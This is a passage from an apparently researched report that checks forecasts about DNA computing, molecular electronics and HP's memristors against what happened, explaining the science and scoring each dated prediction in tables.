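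Very few of these forecasters gave a date. The clearest date is in a February 1996 Times Higher Education article, which said that DNA computers could be faster than ordinary ones within a decade. The article attributed this to scientists at a conference but did not quote any of them saying it, so this report treats the forecast as the newspaper's.

| Forecast | Due date | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Adleman, 1994: molecules might compete with electronics on certain hard problems "in the near term" | None | Unscorable |
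| The Roanoke Times, 1995: DNA should solve some problems a million times faster | None | Unscorable |
| Fischetti, mid-1990s: any practical device is "decades away" | About 2015 | Hit |
| Times Higher Education, 1996: DNA computers could be faster than ordinary ones within a decade | 2006 | Missed |
| Baum, 1996: DNA will never replace the Pentium | None | Unscorable |
| Kari, 1997: DNA computers might well succeed electronic ones | None | Unscorable |

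The score for Fischetti's forecast depends on reading "decades" as at least two decades. Baum's forecast of "never" has no deadline, though it has held for 30 years. One failed forecast with a date is far too little to support a base rate for the field. Most DNA researchers who mentioned ordinary computers said DNA would not replace them, so it would be unfair to say that the group as a whole promised to replace silicon.

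Silicon has since reached some of the speeds that once made DNA computing look promising. Kari estimated that a DNA computer could perform up to 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, about 1.2 million times the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 1997. Supercomputers have now passed 10¹⁸ operations per second (BBVA OpenMind, *Biological Computing of the Future, Thanks to DNA*, 2024).

### The weight of a guess

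A silicon computer can test candidate answers one after another with the same transistors, but a DNA computer that tests them all at once needs at least one strand for each, so the mass of DNA required grows with the number of candidates. In *On the Weight of Computations* (1995), the computer scientist Juris Hartmanis calculated that Adleman's method, applied to 200 cities, would need DNA weighing more than the Earth.

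The sum is easiest for a puzzle made of yes-or-no variables. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations. Suppose that each variable takes up 15 bases on the strand. A mole of bases (6.02 × 10²³ of them) weighs about 330 grams, so one strand for every combination weighs, in grams:

2ⁿ × 15n × 330 ÷ (6.02 × 10²³)

For 70 variables, this means 1.2 × 10²¹ strands of 1,050 bases each, which weigh about 0.7 kilograms. Every extra variable doubles the number of strands and makes each of them slightly longer, so at 100 variables the DNA weighs about a million tonnes.

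Finding routes between cities requires even more DNA, because the number of possible routes more than doubles with each added city. Three Oxford scientists warned in Science in April 1995 that the number of molecules would rise to "unrealistic amounts". Fischetti estimated that a 25-variable travelling salesman problem would require kilograms of DNA and bathtubs of enzymes. A simple calculation is consistent with the DNA estimate if the variables are cities. With the first and last cities fixed and a road between every pair, the other 23 can be visited in about 2.6 × 10²² orders. At 20 bases per city, the strands needed to represent each order once would weigh about 7 kilograms in total.

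DES was an attractive target because its keys were just short enough for DNA to represent every one. By the same formula, one strand for each 56-bit key would weigh only about 0.03 grams, though a working attack would need more DNA than that. AES, which replaced DES as the American standard, has keys of at least 128 bits, and one strand for each 128-bit key would weigh some 360 trillion tonnes.

Greater intelligence might find a method that tests far fewer candidates, but the DNA strands would still have mass, and a silicon computer could often use the better method too. Programs for such puzzles already rule out large groups of candidates at once instead of checking each one.

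### The record of 2002

In 2002, Adleman's team worked on a harder puzzle. In *Solution of a 20-Variable 3-SAT Problem on a DNA Computer*, Braich, Chelyapov and colleagues looked for the one combination of 20 yes-or-no values that satisfied 24 conditions. NASA JPL's *Using Nature's Toolbox, a DNA Computer Solves a Complex Problem* compared this to finding the only car on a lot of a million that meets all 24 of a customer's demands. One demand might be that the car is either a Cadillac, a convertible or red.

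The team made strands of 300 bases, with 15 bases for each variable, covering all 1,048,576 combinations. Each condition had a glass tube of gel containing short pieces of DNA that caught the strands satisfying that condition. An electric field pulled the strands into the first tube, and those that failed the condition passed through. The researchers then warmed the tube to release the captured strands, which moved on to the next tube. After 24 tubes, the remaining strands encoded the right answer.

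The previous record was nine variables, or 512 candidates, according to Physics World. Braich and colleagues thought their problem might be the largest anyone had solved without electronics. But each tube took about four hours, so the filtering alone took about four days, while a desktop computer of 2002 could have checked a million combinations in about a second.

Losses were a more basic problem. By the team's more realistic estimate, a correct strand had at least an 87% chance of surviving each step. At 87%, fewer than 4% of correct strands would survive all 24 steps. The experiment could tolerate such losses because it began with about 300 million copies of every candidate. With the same number of copies, the 70-variable puzzle would need about 200,000 tonnes of DNA instead of 0.7 kilograms.

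Braich and colleagues calculated that their method could handle about 30 variables with the same amount of DNA, and perhaps considerably more if they copied the surviving strands along the way. But they concluded that without technical breakthroughs, optimism about competing with electronic computers on such problems was "not warranted". The founder of the field co-wrote that conclusion less than eight years after his first experiment. NASA JPL, which had helped pay for the work, still opened its press release by saying that DNA "could someday surpass" electronic computers in certain areas.

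Other weaknesses had been known for years. Kari noted, among others, that strands fold up on themselves, stick to the tube walls, break when poured too roughly, and sometimes pair with strands that only nearly match. Amos said that errors too small for a biologist to notice are "absolutely crucial to a computer scientist". Chris Dunworth, one of the designers of the DES attack, told Fischetti that errors would have to fall about a thousandfold for a device to be practical.

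Polak and Keung estimate that a millilitre of DNA solution could perform about 10¹³ computations per second even if mixing took several hours, and that pipetting, purifying and reading the strands would lower this by a factor of ten or 100. They think the result might still beat silicon processors. But Lightmatter's experimental optical chip already performs more than six times as many operations per second as their figure before those losses. Their estimate is also generous, like the accounting of 1994, because it counts every reaction between molecules as a useful computation.

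### From beating silicon to controlling molecules

In 2002 Adleman suggested that DNA computers might also be used to control chemical and biological systems, perhaps inside living cells, much as electronic computers control machines. Ehud Shapiro of the Weizmann Institute in Israel was already working in this direction, and in 2001 had reported a device made of DNA and enzymes that could check whether a list contained an even number of 1s. In 2004 Shapiro's team built one that, in a test tube, detected signs of cancer and released a molecule to attack it. Shapiro later told Genome Technology that the field was "slowly abandoning the vision of competing with silicon computers".

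*On molecular computation*, a 2010 blog post by the Ellington Lab, calls the first phase of DNA computing a "failed technology arc" that drew great excitement and many imitators but little follow-up. It credits the field's revival largely to strand displacement, which Erik Winfree and colleagues at Caltech used to build circuits from 2006.

Strand displacement starts with two paired DNA strands, one a few bases longer than the other. The unpaired end of the longer strand is called a toehold. A third strand that matches the longer one attaches to the toehold, pairs with the rest of the longer strand base by base, and pushes the shorter strand off. The freed strand can then attach to the toehold of another pair and release another strand.

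These reactions can do logic. A gate that releases its output strand only after two different input strands have arrived computes AND, and one that releases it after either arrives computes OR. Because each freed strand sets off the next reaction, a circuit can run through several steps without anyone moving liquid from tube to tube.

DNA computing is still slow. Marta Kwiatkowska, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, said that finding the square root of a four-digit number takes several hours and that the DNA can be used only once, BBVA OpenMind reported in 2024. This matters much less when the input is already a molecule. A DNA circuit can react directly with a strand of RNA (the chemical messenger that cells copy from DNA), whereas an electronic chip would first need a sensor to detect it. Polak and Keung describe circuits that recognise patterns of RNA typical of cancer,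 or of bacterial and viral infections, in as little as 20 minutes.

The circuits have also become larger and more flexible. Cherry and Qian at Caltech built a DNA neural network that recognised handwritten digits of up to 100 pixels. Its most demanding task required more than 300 different DNA molecules. In 2023 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported a set of DNA gates that users could arrange into any of 100 billion circuits. The researchers used it to find square roots, solve quadratic equations and identify RNA associated with kidney cancer.

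The researchers set the strength of each connection in those digit networks themselves, by choosing how much of each strand to add. In 2025 Cherry and Qian published a network in Nature that learns from examples. The researchers add DNA strands that represent training patterns and the right answers, and the reactions store the result as concentrations of other strands. The network can then classify new 100-bit patterns, each equivalent to a ten-by-ten grid of black and white squares. DNA computing is still at the demonstration stage, though its laboratory circuits are far more capable than Adleman's.

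### DNA as an archive

The storage figure from 1994 has led to products. A company saves a file by translating its bits into bases and making DNA strands with that sequence, and reads it back by sequencing the strands. An archive does not need to be fast, so DNA's slowness is a smaller handicap there than in a processor.

The main obstacle is the cost of writing data into DNA. Polak and Keung put the price of 1,024 strands of about 250 base pairs each at over $4,000. At two bits per base pair, those strands could hold at most 64 kilobytes. New ways of making DNA with enzymes might cut the cost by a factor of 10 to 100, but it would still be extremely expensive. Polak and Keung see more promise in assembling long strands from a fixed stock of ready-made pieces, which in theory could bring the cost down to that of electronic or tape storage.

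Companies have started to sell DNA storage. In late 2023 the French company Biomemory offered cards that each held one kilobyte of text in DNA, at about $1,000 for a pair. Twist Bioscience, a large American maker of synthetic DNA, spun off its storage business as Atlas Data Storage in 2025. Cards that hold a page of text are a niche product at best, and storage is a different function from the one forecast. Such a small success doesn't change the Times Higher Education forecast from a miss to a partial, but a real market for DNA archives would.

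## Molecular electronics: forecasts around 2000

Molecular electronics, like DNA computing, was a plan to compute with molecules, but its signals were ordinary electric currents. Each switch would be a single molecule, or a small patch of a layer one molecule thick, between two metal electrodes. A voltage would change the molecule's shape or charge, which would change how easily current could pass through it.

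Supporters expected these switches to be tiny and cheap. Chipmakers pattern silicon by lithography (printing with light), and by 2003 a leading factory cost about $3 billion, according to *Reinventing the Transistor* (MIT Technology Review, 2003). Chemists can make enormous numbers of identical molecules in a flask, and some of these molecules put themselves in place. In *Computing With Molecules* (2000), Reed and Tour describe how their teams at Yale and Rice universities gave each molecule ends containing sulphur, which binds to gold, and dipped a gold surface into a solution of the molecules. The molecules then attached themselves in a dense, orderly layer.

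### Three earlier waves

Choi and Mody describe three earlier attempts at molecular electronics, none of which became mainstream. Westinghouse ran one for the US Air Force from the late 1950s. Its engineers wanted one solid block of material, rather than single molecules, to do the work of a whole circuit, such as converting 110 volts of alternating current to 9 volts of direct current, according to EEJournal. In 1960 the company demonstrated several devices, including a record-player amplifier. A report from that April, reproduced by RF Cafe, said that such systems could be working in missiles or satellites in three to four years. Choi and Mody attribute the programme's failure to the difficulty of turning a futuristic vision into a programme that had to show officials steady progress and compete with silicon.

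The idea of using single molecules as electronic components dates from 1974, when Arieh Aviram of IBM and Mark Ratner of New York University proposed a molecule that would act as a rectifier, a device that lets current flow in only one direction. Time magazine wrote that molecular circuits might make the chips of the day look gargantuan.

One end of Aviram and Ratner's molecule is a donor, which gives up electrons easily. The other is an acceptor, which takes them easily, and a bridge keeps the two apart. Electrons can move from one electrode onto the acceptor, cross to the donor and leave through the other electrode. Moving them the opposite way needs a higher voltage, because they would have to enter at the donor, which does not take electrons easily, and leave from the acceptor, which does not give them up easily. Chemists at the University of Alabama built a diode on this principle in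 1997, 23 years after it was proposed.

*An Overview of the First Half-Century of Molecular Electronics* describes how Forrest Carter of the US Naval Research Laboratory designed molecular wires, switches and logic elements. But the idea's champions at IBM and the Navy never won enough support from their organisations. Choi and Mody count the excitement around 2000 as the fourth wave. Unlike in the earlier waves, researchers could now pass a current through a molecule and measure it.

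### Working switches, 1997 to 2002

According to Kwok and Ellenbogen's *Moletronics* (2002), nobody knew as late as 1996 whether small molecules of this kind could conduct electricity. Reed's group showed that they could by trapping a molecule with a single carbon ring between two metal tips. At five volts, the molecule carried about 0.2 microamperes, or roughly a trillion electrons per second.

In July 1999 Hewlett-Packard (HP) and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) announced a molecular logic gate. Each of its switches was a layer of several million rotaxanes, molecules in which a ring is threaded on a rod with bulky ends that keep it from slipping off. The researchers linked several switches to make an AND gate. But each switch worked only once, because the voltage that opened it changed the molecules permanently.

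The Yale and Rice teams soon had a reversible switch. It consisted of about 1,000 molecules in a hole 30 nanometres wide, and it let through more than 1,000 times as much current when on as when off. A month later they described a similar molecule that worked as a memory. It had a side group that could trap electrons, whose charge blocked the current. The molecule held its bit for nearly ten minutes. Reed and Tour compared this with DRAM, a computer's main working memory, in which a cell keeps its charge for a few milliseconds before it needs refreshing. The comparison was flattering, because flash memory can keep data for years.

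HP next built a crossbar, a grid of crossing wires with a switch at each crossing. In 2002 its researchers laid eight wires across another eight, with rotaxanes in between, to make a 64-bit memory one micrometre square. It stored bits more than ten times as densely as the silicon memory chips of the day, according to IndustryWeek's *Technologies Of The Year*.

The journal Science named molecular electronics its Breakthrough of the Year for 2001. The term had become very broad by then. Charles Lieber's group at Harvard built one of that year's most impressive logic circuits from thin semiconductor wires rather than small organic molecules.

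### Dates and promises

Most of these forecasts assumed that silicon was about to stall. Reed and Tour wrote that many experts expected this around or before 2015, when a single chip factory would cost nearly $200 billion. IndustryWeek reported fears that silicon would reach its limits by the end of the 2000s. All those dates have passed, and chipmakers are still fitting more transistors on a chip. A leading factory now costs more than $25 billion (Ciupa, 2025, *Assembling a molecular computer*), about an eighth of the projected figure. Reed and Tour also thought silicon would almost certainly stall long before it could give robots human-level intellectual abilities, but today's leading AI systems all run on silicon.

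In a sidebar to their article, Reed and Tour wrote that some researchers believed a forced move to molecular circuits could come within the next decade. They also acknowledged there that scientists had no way to connect huge numbers of molecular devices, and wrote in the main text that it was too early to say whether anyone would ever find one. In November 1999, the technology news site Slashdot had reported in *Single Molecule Memory* that the pair thought their molecular memory was three to five years off.

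Reed, Tour and several colleagues founded Molecular Electronics Corporation in late 1999. "I want to see us run up the tail of every chip maker around," Tour told the Houston Chronicle. The newspaper reported that the company might have working prototypes in 12 to 18 months (Fowler, 2000). People close to the company expected the prototypes to be memory devices, according to *Molecular Structure Used in Circuit System*.

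The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for much of the work through a programme called Moletronics. HP's group had a four-year grant of $12.5 million, about half of which went to its university partners. According to Kwok and Ellenbogen, the programme aimed to build a working 16-kilobit molecular memory by 2004, and DARPA saw the potential for a trillion switches in a square centimetre. James Ellenbogen worked at MITRE, a research organisation with its own Moletronics team. At a conference in February 2002, he said that nanoelectronics might be "five to six years ahead of schedule", though he did not say what the schedule was, and that some of the research was almost ready to hand over to industry (Foresight Institute, 2002).

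Stanley Williams, who led HP's group, said in 2002 that the first products, perhaps a replacement for flash memory, could be ready in five to ten years. HP's researchers also said molecular devices could augment silicon chips within the decade and eventually replace them. By 2003 Williams thought HP had "picked the winner", a technology that would keep Moore's law going for another 50 years.

Heath and Ratner, two of the field's leading scientists, made the most careful forecast. In *Molecular Electronics* (2003), they wrote that over the next 10 to 20 years people might increasingly see molecules as active components of electronic circuits, but that this was "hardly a foregone conclusion". They noted that nobody had tested a molecular logic or memory device for reliability or for stability at different temperatures.

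MIT Technology Review (2000) published an opinion piece that called the story of molecular computing a "Big Lie" and complained that similar claims had been appearing since the 1980s without hard evidence. It attacked the promise of molecular computers that would be, in Reed's words, "dirt cheap". The piece also raised a sound technical objection, which was that researchers had shown single switches, but no one had shown how to connect billions of them with wires a dozen atoms thick.

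### Trouble at the contacts

Measuring the current through a molecule requires attaching electrodes to it, and the result depends heavily on how the molecule sits on the metal. Alex Bratkovsky, a theorist in HP's group, admitted to MIT Technology Review that the researchers had disregarded this "for quite a while". They could not control how the molecules lined up, so results varied from one laboratory to the next. Heath and Ratner warned that a poor bond at the contact could partly or completely hide the molecule's own behaviour. Researchers often bonded sulphur to gold because it was easy, not for theoretical reasons.

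Duncan Stewart, an experimental physicist at HP, replaced the specially designed molecules with a plain chain of 18 carbon atoms. In theory the chain should have had no interesting electronic properties, but it switched too. Since it had no moving ring or electron trap, those features might not have been what made the other devices work. Stewart had plenty of data but no theory that fit it. After six months Williams asked him to publish the results and move on to other work.

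One suspected cause of the switching was the electrode metal. A voltage can draw metal atoms into a thin filament that crosses the molecular layer and carries the current, and another voltage can break the filament. Such a device does store a bit, but its molecules do little more than separate the electrodes.

Other evidence supports the original explanation for at least one rotaxane film. Wu, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022) review experiments in which researchers switched the film with the fine tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope. It switched in about 60 billionths of a second, and the experiments suggested that the moving ring, not metal filaments, was the cause. They do not settle what happened between HP's metal wires. HP's group later gave up molecular switches for memristors.

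Even a perfect molecular switch would have lacked gain, the ability to turn a weak signal into a strong one. A transistor has gain because it has a third terminal for control, but the molecular switches had only two. The signal would fade in a long chain of switches, so logic circuits would need amplifiers made of something else. HP had still not demonstrated a solution in 2003.

Ordinary chip wires are far too coarse to connect separately to each nanowire in a molecular crossbar. HP's design solved this problem on paper by running a few pairs of coarse wires across all the nanowires, with a different pattern of connections for each nanowire. A nanowire switched on only when the signals on all the coarse wires matched its pattern. With n pairs, the circuit could select any one of 2ⁿ nanowires, so ten pairs were enough for 1,024. Tour, who was working on a rival approach, still thought that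 connecting everything would be enormously expensive.

Correcting mistakes was also slow, because designing, simulating, making and testing one new molecule could take more than two years. Kwok and Ellenbogen hoped simulations would speed this up, but admitted that no existing model was really satisfactory for a molecular system of appreciable size.

### Fraud and a "midlife crisis"

In 2001 Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported transistors made from carbon-based molecules, which seemed to be what molecular electronics still lacked. According to Discover, several physicists then noticed near-identical graphs in his papers on different experiments. Bell Labs dismissed him in September 2002 after an inquiry found that he had fabricated data.

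The fraud embarrassed the field, but it does not explain why the forecasts failed. The forecasts of 1999 and 2000 came before Schön's molecular transistor papers, and the teams at HP, UCLA, Yale and Rice had their own results, obtained by other methods. His work had more influence on expectations in early 2002, when Kwok and Ellenbogen cited two of his papers as "especially exciting" evidence that the ideas of Moletronics were spreading. When his results were discredited, the field lost its most striking evidence that a molecule could work as a transistor. Paul McEuen of Cornell University, one of the first to raise the alarm, had by then made a transistor from a single atom, but it could not amplify a signal.

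In October 2003 Science ran a news story by Robert Service headlined "Next-generation technology hits an early midlife crisis". A letter to the journal, *More on Molecular Electronics* (2004), objected that progress had been continuous and was "accelerating dramatically". Flood, Stoddart, Steuerman and Heath replied at greater length in *Whence Molecular Electronics?* (December 2004). They conceded that some claims might have been exaggerated, but called talk of a crisis premature. In their view, rectifiers, single-molecule transistors and molecular switches had all withstood scientific scrutiny.

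This was a defence of the physics, not the timetable. A rectifier that behaves as Aviram and Ratner predicted is good science, but it is little evidence of when anyone will sell a memory chip. Amar Flood seems to have accepted this. According to innovations report's *Rapid progress reported in emerging field of molecular electronics*, he said the field was in its infancy and it was too early to predict precisely what would come of it.

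### The 160-kilobit memory

The field's most ambitious circuit appeared in January 2007. James Heath's group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), working with Fraser Stoddart's at UCLA, crossed 400 silicon wires with 400 metal ones and put rotaxane molecules between them. The wires met at 160,000 junctions, each with about 100 molecules, in an area the size of a white blood cell, according to Chemistry World's *Rotaxanes race towards molecular RAM*. The density was 100 gigabits per square centimetre, which the chip industry did not expect to reach until about 2020.

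Many of the junctions were faulty. The only available figure for the share that worked, 30%, is second-hand. It comes from Foresight Institute's *Ultra dense memory device uses molecular nanotechnology*, which cites an article that the Foresight writer could no longer find. The design allowed for faults. The researchers tested the junctions, noted which were bad and stored data only in the good ones.

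Most of the working bits failed after about six cycles of writing and erasing, and none survived more than ten, Wu and colleagues report. The molecules returned to their original state in about an hour, and writing a bit took a 0.2-second pulse. The wires were also too close together for the electrodes that controlled them, so the team had to switch the junctions in groups of nine, according to Scientific American's *Futuristic High-Density Molecular Memory Chip Unveiled*.

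Heath said that the main goal had been to develop a way of manufacturing at molecular dimensions, and that he did not know whether the memory could ever go into a laptop. In a statement from Caltech, he called it "the sort of device that Intel would contemplate making in the year 2020", but he was referring to its density. Flash memory makers have since passed that density with silicon by stacking memory cells in many layers.

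### The marks

| Forecast | Due date | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reed and Tour, 1999, as reported by Slashdot: molecular memory is three to five years off | 2004 | Missed |
| MIT Technology Review, 2000: cheap molecular computers are too good to be true | None | Unscorable |
| "Some researchers", cited by Reed and Tour, 2000: molecules could replace the transistors in today's circuits within a decade | 2010 | Missed |
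| Molecular Electronics Corporation, 2000: working prototypes in 12 to 18 months | Early 2002 | Unscorable |
| DARPA, 2002: a working 16-kilobit molecular memory | 2004 | Late |
| James Ellenbogen, 2002: nanoelectronics may be five to six years ahead of schedule | None | Unscorable |
| HP, 2002: molecular devices could augment silicon chips within the decade | 2012 at the latest | Missed |
| Stanley Williams, 2002: first products in five to ten years | 2012 | Missed |
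| Heath and Ratner, 2003: people may increasingly see molecules as active parts of circuits | 2023 | Partial |
| Stanley Williams, 2003: molecular switches will extend Moore's law by 50 years | 2053 | Not yet due |

None of the forecasts whose dates have passed was a hit, and rating DARPA's as "late" is generous. The junctions in the 2007 memory were in groups of nine, so fewer than 18,000 places could hold separate bits. If only 30% of those worked, the usable memory was well below 16 kilobits.

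The start-up's forecast cannot be scored because nobody said what would count as a prototype. In June 2001 its founders' university teams published a molecular memory cell that stored one bit in about a thousand molecules, according to Foresight Institute's *Prototype molecular RAM cell reported*. This came about ten months after the forecast, slightly sooner than the company had suggested. However, a single cell is much less than a memory chip, and the same teams had already shown a memory molecule before the forecast.

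Heath and Ratner's forecast gets a partial because they predicted only that molecules would be used as an active part of a circuit, and a commercial guitar pedal has used them that way. In 2017 a company called Nanolog Audio began selling the Heisenberg molecular overdrive, which distorts the sound of an electric guitar by sending the signal through a layer of molecules between two contacts. Ciupa calls it the first commercial molecular electronic device. It arrived 20 years after the first molecular diodes, and the company no longer makes it. The pedal doesn't count as a success for the forecasts about memory and processors, because it performs a different function and was far too small a success.

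### Molecular devices in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has built a molecular computer, and Ciupa lists five remaining milestones. Chemists would have to find one family of molecules that can perform all the basic logic operations, then connect a molecular logic gate to a molecular memory. They would then have to assemble many such parts on one surface and add tiny light sources and detectors to carry the signals. Finally, they would have to connect the result to ordinary silicon electronics and run a simple program.

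Much of this research has moved from the electrical switches of 2000 to molecules that absorb and emit light. Light suits molecular logic because the output of one gate can serve as the input of the next. One molecule from 2011 can act as 14 different logic gates, depending on the light researchers shine on it. But it works in solution, and a computer would need its parts fixed in place. None of the four leading families of molecules meets all of Ciupa's requirements, which include low cost and compatibility with existing electronics.

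Electrical devices have advanced too. In a 2022 demonstration, researchers made a memory element from one molecule between two graphene electrodes. A voltage moves part of the molecule between two positions, and the team could write, read and erase the memory repeatedly within a second. A demonstration device from 2025 does something similar with light and takes up to two seconds to change state.

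Small size is a weaker argument for molecules than it was. Wu and colleagues say that the features of silicon chips are now comparable in size to molecules, and cite a Samsung process below 5 nanometres. This is an overstatement, because such figures are labels rather than measured sizes. Silicon logic has roughly 10 billion transistors per square centimetre, still only about a hundredth of the trillion switches that DARPA had in mind. But the chips that Kwok and Ellenbogen wanted to beat had only 10 to 50 million transistors each, so silicon has closed much of the gap.

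The commercial successes have mostly been in sensing. Roche sold a blood analyser that used molecules designed on the principles of molecular logic. The molecules glow when they bind sodium, potassium or calcium, but they carry no current between electrodes. The analyser gave results within 30 seconds, and its sales passed $50 million between 2008 and 2013. A chip from Roswell comes closer to the original idea. Each of its more than 16,000 sensors has a molecular wire whose resistance changes when a target molecule attaches to it. The chip is made with standard semiconductor manufacturing processes.

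Putting molecules into an ordinary processor or memory chip would be harder because the heat of manufacturing could destroy them. Nanowerk (2026) reported in January that organic molecules break down above 200 °C, while standard manufacturing steps can exceed 400 °C. The proposed solution is to build the conventional wiring first and add the molecules in the final stages.

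## Memristors: forecasts from 2008 to 2015

The memristor came from the HP group that had spent years on molecular switches. Its rotaxane devices behaved erratically, and Stanley Williams and his colleagues took a long time to find out why. According to MIT Technology Review's *Machine Dreams* (2015), the switching came from a layer of titanium that the researchers had used to glue the molecules to the electrodes, and the molecules themselves were irrelevant. That would also explain why Duncan Stewart's plain carbon chains had switched.

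In May 2008 HP announced that devices based on titanium dioxide were memristors, a kind of circuit element that Leon Chua of the University of California, Berkeley, had predicted in 1971. Williams then repeatedly gave dates for products, so his forecasts are unusually easy to check.

### Chua's fourth element

Circuit theory describes a component with four quantities: the voltage across it (v), the current through it (i), the charge that has passed through it (q) and the flux (φ). Charge is current added up over time, and flux here is voltage added up over time. Three familiar components each link a pair of these quantities. Chua noticed that no known component linked flux and charge, and proposed one that would.

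| Component | Equation | Quantities it links |
|---|---|---|
| Resistor | dv = R di | Voltage and current |
| Capacitor | dq = C dv | Charge and voltage |
| Inductor | dφ = L di | Flux and current |
| Memristor | dφ = M dq | Flux and charge |

Dividing both sides of the last equation by a short interval of time gives a more familiar form:

v = M(q) × i

This is Ohm's law, except that the memristor's resistance M depends on how much charge has passed through it. A memristor resembles a pipe that widens as water flows one way, narrows as it flows the other way, and keeps its width when the water stops. If M never changed, the component would be an ordinary resistor.

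*The missing memristor found*, by Strukov, Snider and colleagues, described HP's version, a film of titanium dioxide a few nanometres thick between two metal electrodes. Pure titanium dioxide conducts badly, but one side of the film is short of oxygen. Each missing oxygen atom leaves a vacancy, which carries a positive charge and makes the material around it conduct better. A voltage in one direction pushes the vacancies into the pure side, so the conducting part grows and the resistance falls. The opposite voltage pulls them back. With no voltage they stay where they are, so the device keeps its bit without power.

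The paper treats the film as two resistors in a row. If the film has thickness D and the conducting part has width w, then:

resistance = R_ON × (w/D) + R_OFF × (1 − w/D)

R_ON is the resistance of a fully conducting film and R_OFF that of a fully pure one. In one of the paper's simulations these are 100 and 16,000 ohms, so a boundary halfway across gives 8,050 ohms. The boundary moves at a speed proportional to the current, which means that its position depends on the total charge. When R_ON is much smaller than R_OFF, the result is close to:

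M(q) = R_OFF × (1 − μ × R_ON × q / D²)

Here μ measures how easily the vacancies move. The effect of a given charge is proportional to 1/D², so it is a million times larger in a film one nanometre thick than in one a micrometre thick, and is easy to miss in anything large.

### Whether HP had found it

The equation holds only until the boundary reaches the edge of the film, and Strukov and colleagues described the device as a perfect memristor only within a limited range. Outside that range they put it in a broader class, "memristive systems", which Chua and a colleague had defined in 1976. The simple equation also predicts switching that is too slow. With the paper's example values, vacancies take 10 milliseconds to cross a 10-nanometre film at one volt, but by 2010 HP had devices that switched in about a nanosecond. Strukov and colleagues noted that the enormous electric fields in such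 thin films could make the vacancies move much less regularly.

Kim, Pershin and colleagues (2019), in *An experimental proof that resistance-switching memory cells are not memristors*, tested memory cells against Chua's definition. They wired each cell in series with a capacitor, which stored any charge that passed through the cell. When the capacitor was empty again, the net charge through the cell was zero, so a true memristor should have returned to its starting resistance. A copper-based cell that started at 53,000 ohms passed this test after a weak pulse but failed after a stronger one, ending at 19,500 ohms. Two types of commercial cell were each tested more than 30 times and also failed most of the tests. None of these cells used titanium dioxide, but a model that HP's group had developed for tantalum oxide, a closer relative, showed the same mismatch.

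Other critics objected to the theory. *The Missing Memristor has Not been Found* (Vongehr and Meng, 2015) argued that the device Chua proposed in 1971 needs magnetism, which plays no part in HP's device, and that films like HP's had been well known since the 1960s. *The case for rejecting the memristor as a fundamental circuit element* (2018), by Abraham, an Intel engineer, argued that the memristor is not a fundamental element. Chua accepted HP's claim, and an August 2026 review, *Analysis and Applications of Neuromorphic Memristors in Artificial Intelligence Computing*, still credits HP with validating Chua's prediction.

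Kim and colleagues make a strong case that real memory cells do not obey Chua's equation. But a memory chip needs only two lasting resistances that a circuit can tell apart, so the dispute has little bearing on whether HP's forecasts were reasonable. It is more relevant to why products lagged behind the forecasts, because calling the cells memristors made an old effect look like a discovery of 2008. Researchers had by then been reporting switching in thin films for nearly 50 years, and no one had turned it into a major product.

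The name also caused commercial arguments. Many companies were developing similar cells but called them resistive memory, or ReRAM. Williams counted these as memristors, and eeNews Europe's *HP, Hynix delay memristor debut* suggested that patents might be the reason for the disagreement.

### The launch dates

In April 2010 Williams said that HP could have a competitor to flash memory in three years, Deccan Herald reported. The new memory would store 20 gigabytes per square centimetre, at least twice the density he expected flash to reach by then. The forecast rested on laboratory devices that had survived hundreds of thousands of reads and writes. HP also suggested that memristors could one day succeed silicon "on a larger scale", according to eWeek's *HP Labs Outlines Breakthroughs in Memristor Chip Research*.

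HP no longer made chips, so it needed a manufacturer. At the end of August 2010 it announced an agreement with the South Korean memory maker Hynix, now SK hynix, to develop ReRAM together. *HP, Hynix to Commercialize the Memristor* (LaPedus, 2010) reported that Williams said end-user products were due by the end of 2013. Engadget reported that he had stressed several times that this was a goal, not a commitment. The announcement from SK hynix (2010) gave no date.

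HP's case rested on measurements of single devices. At an industry meeting in August 2011, Nickel (2011), in *Memristive Memory*, compared HP's results with existing kinds of memory:

| | Memristor | Flash | DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write a bit | About 0.2 nanoseconds | 200,000 nanoseconds | 10–50 nanoseconds |
| Energy per bit | 1–3 picojoules | 10,000 picojoules | 2 picojoules |
| Writes before a cell wears out | Over 10¹² | 10³–10⁶ | 10¹⁶ |

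Williams made the boldest forecasts two months later, at a conference in Seville. He said HP and Hynix would launch a replacement for flash in summer 2013, according to OFweek's *取代NAND闪存,惠普和海力士拟于2013年推出忆阻器* (2011), which reprinted an English-language report of the speech. He thought the price per bit could be a tenth that of flash once the companies had covered their development costs. "Flash is a done deal," he said, according to Computerworld New Zealand (2011). He expected a competitor to DRAM to follow possibly in 2014 and "certainly by 2015", as Spy Hunter quoted him in *HP To Introduce Flash Memory Replacement In 2013*. HP would then replace SRAM, the fast memory inside processors. An HP spokesperson, however, said there was no definitive product roadmap yet.

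By the following summer the launch had slipped to 2014 at the earliest, TechSpot reported. In a discussion published by the Kavli Foundation, Williams said that HP would have "something technologically viable" by the end of 2013, and that "the science and technology are the easy part". The difficulty was economic, because memristors would take sales from Hynix's own flash business. *How Atomic Scale Devices Are Transforming Electronics* (Brown, 2012) also records Williams's rule of thumb that development costs at least ten times as much as research, and commercialisation ten times as much again.

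### The Machine

In June 2014 HP made the memristor central to a much larger plan, a new computer called the Machine. Ordinary computers keep data in slow permanent storage and copy it into fast DRAM to work on it. The Machine would hold everything in one huge pool of memristor memory that was both fast and permanent, and light would carry data between the memory and the processors. About three-quarters of the researchers at HP Labs were working on it, according to AIwire's *HP Puts Memristors At The Heart Of A New Machine* (2014).

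Martin Fink, HP's chief technology officer, said a planned eight-rack version would be about six times as fast as Japan's K supercomputer on a test of random memory updates and use an eightieth of the power. He also held up a prototype and described a future smartphone with 100 terabytes of storage. HP planned to have sample memristor chips in 2015, memory modules in 2016, and the finished computer by the end of the decade.

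That same year, HP's chief architect, Kirk Bresniker, said that the devices needed more work, and HP and its partners were still searching for the best combination of elements to make them from, according to Scientific American's *Transistor Successor Set to Bring on "The Machine" Age Soon*. This is hard to reconcile with the claim two years earlier that technology was the easy part.

In April 2015 HP still had no memristor chips that a computer could use. Hynix was sending the company wafers on which researchers could test memristors one at a time. Fink and Williams said prototype memory chips might arrive in 2016, but a Hynix spokesman said there was "no specific time line".

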